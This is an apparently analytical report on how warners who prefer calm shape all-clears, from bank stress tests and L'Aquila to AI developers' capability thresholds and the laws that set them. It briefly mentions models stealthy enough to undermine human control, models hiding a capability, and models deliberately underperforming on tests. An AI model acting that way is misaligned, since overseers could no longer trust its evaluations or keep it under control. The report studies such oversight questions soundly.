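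## All-clear signals from warners who prefer calm

Some warners want less protective action than the audience would take on its own. A mayor may worry about the tourist season, a regulator about a bank that rumours could ruin, and a company about a product that new safeguards would delay. Their audience is already inclined to act, and they use an all-clear to persuade it not to.

### The best rule for a warner who wants calm

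Suppose the town enters a dangerous season in which its prior is 0.40. Its costs are unchanged, so its action threshold is still 0.25. The town now shelters by default and pays 25 each period. The warner has perfect instruments and wants the town to shelter as rarely as possible.

An all-clear changes the town's behaviour only if it brings the posterior down to 0.25 or lower. The warner will clear every safe period, because each correct all-clear makes the message more believable. If it also clears a share y of the dangerous periods, the posterior after an all-clear is

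0.40y / (0.40y + 0.60),

which is no higher than 0.25 as long as y is no more than 1/2. The warner therefore clears every safe period and half of the dangerous ones:

| | Alarm | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| No hazard | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Over 1,000 periods, the warner gives the all-clear 800 times and is wrong in a quarter of them, while every alarm is true. The town loses 25 by sheltering in each of the 200 alarm periods and 100 in each of the 200 hazards that follow an all-clear. Its average loss is 25 per period, the same as if it always sheltered. An honest warner with the same instruments would have reduced the average loss to 10.

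Under this rule, the share of all-clears that are wrong equals the audience's action threshold. When precautions are cheap, that threshold is low, so a warner who wants calm must be right in nearly every all-clear. The warner can still miss many hazards. With a threshold of 0.01 and a prior hazard probability of 0.02, 99% of the all-clears would be correct, but the warner would have cleared about half of the real hazards.

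*Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of rule for a tax authority that wants to discourage cheating. The authority knows whether its enforcement is strong or weak. It admits to weak enforcement only some of the time, and taxpayers cheat only when they are certain that enforcement is weak. With the town's numbers, the authority admits half of the weak cases.

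Their taxpayers decide twice, though, and those who cheat the first time learn something about the odds of getting caught. That makes a first attempt worth more than its immediate payoff, so people are tempted to cheat even when they put the probability of weak enforcement below 0.25. If cheats escape 80% of the time under weak enforcement and 40% under strong, the authority has to bring that probability down to 0.21, which means admitting to weak enforcement in 61% of the cases where it occurs. An authority that can see who cheated does better by withholding information at first and promising to give it later to those who didn't cheat.

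### How the two kinds of warner differ

| | Wants action (prior 0.10) | Wants calm (prior 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards with no alarm | 0% | 50% |
| Safe periods with an alarm | 33% | 0% |
| Alarms that are false | 75% | 0% |
| Silences or all-clears that are wrong | 0% | 25% |

The priors differ because each warner needs to persuade the audience only when the audience would otherwise take the action that warner dislikes. At a prior of 0.10, the audience is calm by default, so a warner who wants calm would say nothing and miss every hazard.

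People who judge warners by their false alarms would think a warner who prefers calm was flawless. This warner's errors can also be harder to see, because a false alarm always comes to light when nothing happens, but a wrong all-clear may go unnoticed if the danger was a weakness that nobody exploited.

The contrast is less sharp when the warner has only a forecast. Suppose forecasts are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the audience's threshold for acting is 0.25. The warner's best rule is to give the all-clear for forecasts below 0.5, because those forecasts average exactly 0.25. Half of the all-clears then go out on forecasts between 0.25 and 0.5, which the audience would have acted on if it had seen them. About one in four alarms is now false too.

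An official who merely thinks people are too jumpy can still be useful to them. If the official's own threshold is 0.4, the official gives the all-clear for forecasts below 0.4, and the audience's average loss is 23, compared with 25 under the pure calm rule and about 21.9 if the audience sees every forecast.

### When fear does the damage

In these examples the audience would be better off with the truth. Reassurance has a stronger justification when fear itself can cause the harm. A bank that could repay everyone given enough time can fail if its creditors all withdraw at once, and each creditor is right to withdraw if the others are about to.

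The two-player example in *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows how hard such a panic is to prevent. Each bank has two creditors. A creditor who withdraws gets 1, and one who stays gets 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. A good bank survives whatever its creditors do, a bad bank fails whatever they do, and a medium bank survives only if neither creditor withdraws. Suppose that out of 100 banks 10 are good, 80 are medium and 10 are bad, and nobody knows which is which. Both creditors might stay, but one who expects the other to withdraw expects only the good banks to survive, so staying is worth 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, less than the 1 from withdrawing. A regulator who plans for the worst has to assume that all 80 medium banks will fail.

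Announcing which 10 banks are bad doesn't solve this. At the remaining 90, a creditor who expects the other to run still gets only 0.22 on average by staying. Publishing every bank's condition doesn't help either, because the creditors of a medium bank would then know that it can't survive a withdrawal.

The regulator can save a few medium banks by hiding them among the good ones. If it gives a "pass" to the 10 good banks and 9 of the medium ones, a creditor of a passed bank expects at least 2 × 10/19, or 1.05, from staying, whatever the other creditor does, so all the creditors of passed banks stay. The calm warner also mixes weak cases with strong ones, but here the creditors gain, because the weaker banks survive when they stay.

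Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study the harder case in which a regulator faces investors who have private information. The best policy leads all investors to do the same thing while keeping them from agreeing on how sound the bank is. An investor who stays shouldn't be able to tell whether the others are staying because the bank is certain to survive or because they expect everyone else to stay. Under some conditions, the regulator gains nothing by disclosing more than a pass or fail. The best test may pass some middling banks and fail slightly stronger ones, since this makes a bank's true strength harder to work out.

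Basak and Zhou get a much better result by changing when the regulator speaks. The regulator promises that at a set date, soon, it will sound an alert if the bank is by then certain to fail, whether because it was bad all along or because somebody has already withdrawn. Waiting and then withdrawing from a failing bank costs a creditor a small amount, c. Nobody would wait and then withdraw regardless, because withdrawing at once would be cheaper. So anyone who waits will follow the alert. Even if the other creditor runs immediately, waiting is worth at least

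2 × 0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − c),

which is more than 1 if c is below 1/9. Both creditors therefore wait, no alert sounds at the medium banks, and all of them survive.

| Policy | Medium banks sure to survive (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| No announcement | 0 |
| Publishing every bank's condition | 0 |
| Pass or fail before anyone can withdraw | 9 |
| Timely alert | 80 |

The alert has to take withdrawals into account. If it reflected only the bank's books, a creditor who waited could receive no alert and still lose everything because the other creditor had run. The alert also depends on creditors' doubts. They wait because they don't know whether the bank is good or bad, so a regulator who announces early that it isn't bad can bring the panic back.

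This regulator does not need to commit to an alert policy in advance. It wants only to prevent failure and sounds the alert only when failure is certain, so it gains nothing by lying. But a regulator that also wanted to delay the collapse of a doomed bank would be tempted to keep quiet, so its silence would reassure creditors less. A mistaken alert makes every creditor withdraw and can bring down a sound bank.

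The alert must also come quickly, because creditors won't wait if the bank could fail at any moment, and it must come sooner when confidence is lower. Basak and Zhou compare the alert to the 2009 US stress test, an official check on whether large banks could withstand a deeper recession. Regulators announced the test's procedures on 10 February and its results on 7 May, and several studies judged it effective. Basak and Zhou cite one author's view that Europe's tests did less good because they came too late. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) proposes an even quieter policy, in which the designer says nothing while people are doing what she wants and releases partial information only if they lose faith.

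Disclosing the condition of banks can do harm even without causing a panic. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, point out that banks can share risks only while nobody knows which of them will suffer the losses, just as no one can insure a house that everyone knows is about to burn down. Some disclosure may still be necessary before anyone will trade with the banks. In a 2015 version of the paper, they concluded that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and something in bad times. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a regulator's silence alone whether it serves the banking system or protects a failing bank.

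### Playing down an epidemic

In an epidemic, a government can have reasons both to play down the disease and to exaggerate it. *Informing the Public About a Pandemic* found that a government benefits from playing down a disease if it values the economy much more than health. *The Credibility of Communication in a Pandemic* (2024) gives a reason to exaggerate, since people may overlook the risk that their own contacts pose to others. So a government that plays down a disease probably cares enough about the economy to override that concern.

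*When to downplay the severity of COVID-19* (2021), an ESMT Berlin press release about the first of these studies, describes governments as more likely to "misrepresent data" where economic disparity is high. That wording is stronger than the theory requires, because a government in a persuasion model can play down a disease by reporting in broad categories, without publishing false figures.

### L'Aquila

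By the end of March 2009, small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for more than three months. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's civil protection department, arranged for a panel of experts to meet there on 31 March. In a phone call the day before, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, he told a regional official that the meeting was meant to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries. According to AGI (2016), he wanted to "reassure the people". His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, reassured them in a television interview. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people.

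The motive fits the model well, and so does the default, at least on the prosecution's account, in which residents who would otherwise have left their homes after a tremor stayed indoors because of the reassurance. But a rational audience should not have accepted the all-clear. A night in the car is a minor inconvenience compared with losing a life, so the residents' threshold for leaving must have been very low, and only an all-clear that was almost never wrong could have justified staying inside. Seismologists can't offer that, because they can't predict earthquakes. There was also no published rule telling residents what a reassurance meant. They seem to have been persuaded by cheap talk from an official whose words went well beyond the evidence.

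The courts disagreed about who was responsible. In 2012 the trial judge sentenced the six experts and De Bernardinis to six years each. Physics World reports that the judge blamed them for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation". In 2014 appeal judges cleared the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they convicted him over 13 deaths and acquitted him over 16 others. Italy's highest court upheld the experts' acquittal in November 2015.

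*Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017) discusses the high court's written ruling, which accepted that the panel had been substantially right to call the earthquake unpredictable but held De Bernardinis liable for what he had told the public. Another judge acquitted Bertolaso in 2016 and found nothing criminal in the phone call. L'Indipendente (2024) reports that in a later civil case over the deaths of students, judges found no proof that any panel member except De Bernardinis had set out to reassure people.

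In the economic models, the warner is a single party, but at L'Aquila one group assessed the evidence and an official turned its assessment into a message. "Nobody can predict this" became "there is no danger" in the process. An audience that hears only the message can't tell how much certainty was added.

### When an AI developer reports that a model is below a threshold

Some AI developers publish capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that are supposed to trigger safeguards or disclosure. A report that a new model has not crossed one of these thresholds is an all-clear. The developer usually bears the cost of safeguards and delay, so it has a reason to prefer calm, although it could also suffer if a model it had cleared did serious harm. It can't justify reassurance as a bank regulator can, because public fear of a model doesn't give it new abilities.

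Suppose the audience thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has some dangerous ability and wants safeguards if the chance is above 25%. The developer runs a test that never gives a false positive but finds the ability in only half of the models that have it. After a clean result, the chance falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60), or 25%, so the audience is just willing to go without safeguards. Running this test and reporting the result accurately is the calm warner's best rule. The developer can follow it with moderate testing effort, without hiding or falsifying anything.

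If a test found the ability 90% of the time, a negative result would bring the chance that the model has it down to about 6%. "We tested for it and did not find it" is therefore hard to interpret without the test's hit rate. A developer could estimate that rate by running the test on a model deliberately trained to have the ability. It could also let outsiders try to bring out the ability with more time or better tools, since an audience shouldn't have to trust that the developer tried hard enough.

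Test results often give the developer a probability instead of a definite answer, in which case the wording of the all-clear depends on who carries the burden of proof. A developer might report that a model has not crossed a threshold whenever it thinks a crossing is less likely than not. This seemingly fair standard puts the cutoff at 0.5, which is what a warner who cared only about calm would choose in the earlier forecast example for an audience with a threshold of 0.25.

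Saying "we cannot rule it out" shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Suppose the developer says it has ruled out the ability only when the probability is below 0.05, and says "we cannot rule it out" when the probability is between 0.05 and 0.5. The probability averages 0.275 when it makes the second statement, so the audience will want safeguards whenever it hears it. The audience will then go without safeguards in only 5% of cases, compared with 50% under the single all-clear. A developer that wanted only calm would never separate the two statements, so one that does, and pays for precautionary safeguards as a result, is giving up something that a warner who prefers calm would keep.

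If the developer used "we cannot rule it out" for a slightly narrower range of probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.4, the average would be 0.225 and the same audience would do nothing. A developer might also use the phrase to avoid blame if something goes wrong later, or because a reputation for dangerously capable models attracts customers. If it attached the phrase to every model it released, the audience would learn nothing from it. Publishing even a rough probability would let people distinguish a 6% chance from a 45% chance, both of which the phrase covers.

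## Capability thresholds of AI developers and regulators as alarm rules

When an AI developer clears a new model, it applies a rule it wrote earlier. Anthropic published the first such rule, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. By March 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

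A framework of this kind names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, gives some account of how the developer will test for it, and states what will happen if a model turns out to have it. The ability and the tests together work like an alarm rule. Unlike a hazard agency, the developer pays for much of the response itself.

Nobody appears to have fitted a formal persuasion model to these thresholds, so the mapping in this section is this report's own reading.

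### What the three developers fix in advance

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds. A model crosses the lower biological threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon that could do harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The other two cover AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it and AI that automates research.

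OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during the development of a Critical one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For each level, Google recommends how well developers should protect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from theft.

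| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Left open | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | "Early warning" tests and expert judgement |
| Trigger | In words | In words | In words, with earlier alert thresholds |
| Consequence | Keep or extend current safeguards, publish risk reports | Safeguards before release or during development | Safeguards and a risk review before release |
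| Who decides whether a model has crossed | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Who may change the rule | The board | Company leaders | Google |

None of the three frameworks has a numerical trigger. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. In this respect the frameworks resemble the US volcano levels more than the World Health Organization's 2009 influenza phases, and for a similar reason: the evidence keeps taking forms that nobody foresaw.

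The frameworks are also unclear about who the alarms are for. Some are for the developer's own staff, who then have to build safeguards. Others should prompt governments and rival companies to act, but the commitment to inform them can be weak. If a Google model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, the company only "aims" to share information with the authorities.

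### Who may rewrite the rule

The public can see whether a forecast storm arrives, but people outside an AI company cannot see a model cross a capability threshold. They depend on the developer both to measure the model's capabilities and to keep the alarm rule unchanged. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and Google had issued four by April.

Many of Anthropic's changes loosened its earlier commitments. In 2023 it promised tests every three months, a set amount of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and a wide safety margin between the tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and replaced the other two promises with general requirements. It also stopped tying thresholds to tests chosen in advance, arguing that such tests can miss new risks or set off the alarm too early. Instead, it had to make a positive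 case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This is a stricter standard because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but outsiders could no longer point to a test score that required Anthropic to act.

In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it.

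Each change had a plausible reason. But a warner would give an explanation for a new version whether it had learned something about its instruments or found the old cutoff inconvenient, so the audience has difficulty telling which happened. Anthropic helps by publishing every version and a list of changes. It also admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving them out lowers a test's hit rate.

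AI developers still face few outside checks. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request a review at any time. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member, criticises Google for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

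### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic originally hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other developers to act. In its February 2026 explanation of why it was rewriting the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it saw each crossing as a possible moment for the whole industry to act. It would add safeguards to its own model, then use the test results to urge others to do the same.

This mostly failed, partly because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a problem it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such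 a study ends.

A test can become a weaker alarm as more harmless models pass it, even if it still catches every dangerous one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can really help a novice make a weapon, and that every such model passes a certain quiz. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability to 71%. If harmless models have learned so much biology that 80% of them pass, a pass raises it only to 24%.

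A probability of 0.24 may be enough for the company to add filters to its own product, but it is much less likely to persuade a government to regulate an industry. Anthropic writes that its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action by others.

A warner who cared only about getting governments to act would have hidden the doubt. Suppose the government acts when it puts the probability that a model has crossed the threshold at 0.5 or higher, and that 60% of the models Anthropic worries about are ambiguous cases with a probability of 0.24, while 40% are clear cases with a probability of 0.9. If Anthropic announced "this model has crossed" for all of them, the government's estimate would be just over 0.5 each time, and it would always act. Anthropic instead told people which kind of case it had. It also had no clear biological cases to mix with the ambiguous ones,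 and a warner can't produce a strong alarm with only weak evidence.

Ambiguity about whether thresholds had been crossed may not have been the decisive obstacle to government action. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety. Since no threshold has been unmistakably crossed, nobody knows whether the governments would have acted if one had.

### Safeguards without proof

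In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous biological content and better protection of the model's weights. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that requires these safeguards. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

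OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These alarms had a low cutoff, and a warner who uses one accepts that some alarms will be false. The false ones are nearly impossible to count, because if the filters work and no attack follows, nobody finds out whether the model could have helped with one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an exception. Google at first couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for weapons of mass destruction, but later analysis satisfied the company that it had not.

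Whether the cutoff is sensible depends on whose costs and losses it reflects. A company that adds safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 0.05 is acting as if it stands to lose twenty times what the safeguards cost. An epidemic on the scale of Covid-19 would cost the world far more than twenty times the price of safeguards such as filters, so the world as a whole would want them at a much lower probability.

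A developer bears only part of the loss from a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost the world 1,000, of which 100 would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost business, and that either safeguards or a pause in development would prevent it. Safeguards cost the developer 5, and a pause costs it 60. Its thresholds for acting are 0.05 for safeguards (5/100) and 0.60 for a pause (60/100). If the world's costs of acting are no higher than the developer's, its thresholds are at most 0.005 and 0.06. At a probability of 0.2, safeguards are better than doing nothing for both the developer and the world, but a pause is better than doing nothing only for the world.

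So a developer's caution when measures are cheap is little evidence of how it would behave when they are expensive. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It doubts that it could meet the higher levels of its old policy on its own, and cites a report by the research organisation RAND that protecting weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". The cheap measures also burden other people, including biologists whose legitimate questions the filters block. Anthropic exempts some trusted users, which reduces this burden.

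Google openly weighs such drawbacks in its framework, though without numbers. For a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends only moderate security, because defenders could adapt and stricter measures would slow innovation. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, it recommends much stronger security despite the drawbacks, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

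### Google's early warnings

A developer that starts building safeguards only after a model crosses a critical level will not have them ready in time. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, so that an alert goes off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

The right gap between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by 3 points a month, and the developer runs its full assessment every six months. The alert has to sound at 62. If progress becomes twice as fast, the alert has to sound at 44, or the developer has to test more often. Google's framework allows for both adjustments. Such an alert should usually be false, in that the model is still below the critical level, but it is useful because it gives the developer time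 to respond.

After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which normally adds safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved easier than its designers thought, but a company might also do it because it was tired of the alarm. A published record of each move, with the old and new values, would let outsiders judge whether it was justified.

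The biology alert shows how changing a rule can keep an alarm from going off. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert in 2025. Google revised its framework that September and reported in November that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under the revised version, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a difficult virology test, so a reader would have been wrong to infer from the missing alert that the newer model was less capable. Google kept its safeguards, so the rule change may have had little practical effect, but it made the two reports hard to compare.

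Google's cyber alert has remained on. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set but completed none of the 13 in its newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same conclusion for the next version. When an alert stays on across several models, the audience learns less from it each time, unless the developer also publishes how far away the critical level is.

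In April 2026 Google updated Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) to add "tracked capability levels", which it presented as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level marks a smaller danger that matters in itself and calls for a proportionate response, unlike an alert threshold, which signals that a critical level is near. In the cost-loss rule, both the cost of responding (C) and the loss at stake (L) are smaller for a tracked level than for a critical one.

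Google has set two of these levels so far. One covers help with weapons that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. The other applies when a model is stealthy enough, and understands its own situation well enough, that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The GovAI commentary welcomes the new levels but finds them vague. Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level.

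That second level also poses an unusual measurement problem, because a model stealthy enough to reach it might hide that it has. The warning models discussed earlier do not include instruments that might deliberately deceive the warner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses both tracked levels and, for biology, includes a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

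### The dropped pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. The new version drops that commitment and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, mainly keeping or extending its current safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which led to a separate dispute.

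Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose three developers each add 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, 12 in all. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone can make things worse holds here only if the other two become much more dangerous after the pause. If each then adds 6.5 points, the total rises to 13.

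Pausing might also persuade others to stop. In this example, a pause would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in eleven chance of leading to an industry-wide halt that cut the risk to 2%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strong a warning a pause would be. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying the release. After two and a half years of slow government action, Anthropic evidently expects less than they do from either a pause or a report.

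The old promise also discouraged honesty. In the earlier example, a developer that has to pause after declaring a crossing won't want to declare one until it is 60% sure. Williams and Freund report that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. A declaration that obliges the company to publish its reasoning, but not to stop, burdens it much less, so it has less reason to distort the result. The World Health Organization made a similar choice when it separated its pandemic phases from the response to them.

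Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but object to how Anthropic used it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people relied on them and that breaking them makes later cooperation between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were very clear.

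The promise mattered to those people because it made continued development a sign that the company had not found an unacceptable risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's next model is unacceptably risky, and that the company would recognise 80% of such cases. If it is certain to pause when it recognises one, an outsider who sees it continue can lower the estimate to about 5%. If there is only an even chance that it would keep its promise, the estimate should be 13%. If it would never pause, the outsider learns nothing from seeing it continue, and the estimate stays at 20%. On the critics' account, anyone who took a job at Anthropic or supported it because of the 5% estimate had been too reassured.

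From October 2024, the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and argued for regulation to the US government. A careful reader could therefore have thought a pause far from certain. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had presented the clause as meant for emergencies, whereas it now says it may cross the thresholds first unless others hold back too.

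Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic judges whether either situation applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Rivals can at least infer from these conditions that if they all make their precautions visible, Anthropic has to match them.

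Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the escape clause. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. Their main worries are that the company still largely evaluates its own work, and that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. Being honest that the company wouldn't have kept the promise does seem better than leaving the promise in place. But sounding the old alarm would have done the company great harm, while sounding the new one does it little, so outsiders need to check the new alarm more.

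### Triggers set by governments

Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must justify their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Governments have begun to set their own triggers, and the simplest depends on the amount of computation used to train a model rather than on the model's capabilities.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold.

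A developer can work out whether a model will meet this trigger before training begins, and the model can't avoid it by underperforming. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that the trigger flags all 5 along with 25 harmless ones. Its false-alarm ratio is then 83%, so a flagged model has about a 0.17 chance of being dangerous. If the extra duties cost 10 per model and prevent a loss of 100 when the model is dangerous, the action threshold is 0.10, and the trigger is accurate enough to justify them. If the consequence were a ban that cost 50, the threshold would be 0.50, and the trigger wouldn't be accurate enough.

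An over-inclusive trigger therefore makes sense as long as it only leads to closer inspection. It also becomes less accurate over time. If developers come to train 60 of every 100 models above the line, and the same 5 are dangerous, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls to 0.083, and the duties are no longer worth imposing. The trigger also misses more dangerous models as better methods let developers build them with less computing power.

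Other laws make developers publish a rule but leave its content largely to them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous abilities. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both laws draw on the companies' own voluntary frameworks, as do parts of the EU's rules.

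A law like California's supplies some of the commitment that voluntary frameworks lack. In the persuasion models, however, commitment on its own mainly helps the warner. The town gained nothing from a warner who followed a rule that suited the warner, and a developer that prefers calm could comply fully with a framework that rarely triggers an alarm. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes a little further. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached, and must give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The AI Office therefore sees some of the developer's evidence, though the developer still writes the tiers.

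Legal force may also push developers towards vaguer promises, for the same reason that American agencies avoid strict rules in their manuals. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate compliance framework to meet their legal duties. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the risks it considers most important. The GovAI commentary calls the separation unnecessary and welcomes the fact that Google hasn't done the same. Outsiders now have to read two documents to learn what Anthropic or OpenAI has bound itself to do, and the better-known one may not be the one a court would enforce.

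## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold was public, and an outside evaluator had seen much of the company's private evidence, so the episode allows a closer test of the persuasion model than most alarms do.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because it feared that a model able to advance AI development would bring changes faster than the company could evaluate them. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February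 2026, then revised how it judges this threshold on 2 April and again on 8 July. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July wording gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

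Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so two years give a gain of 81 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in one year, which normally takes three.

Researchers can therefore become much more productive without meeting the threshold. On the day the July version took effect, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated that coding tools alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on the company's figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of his colleagues disagreed, but even if his estimate is right, progress may have sped up by much less than a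 factor of two.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided how to treat a case in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI brought it back to the old rate. AI would then have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and this progress might simply continue at the old rate. This reading of the danger is sensible, but it makes the alarm harder to trigger, and Anthropic adopted it one week before the date that its next risk assessment covered.

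The word "expect" leaves even more to the company's judgment, because the policy doesn't specify by what date the doubling must happen or how probable it must be.

### The August all-clear

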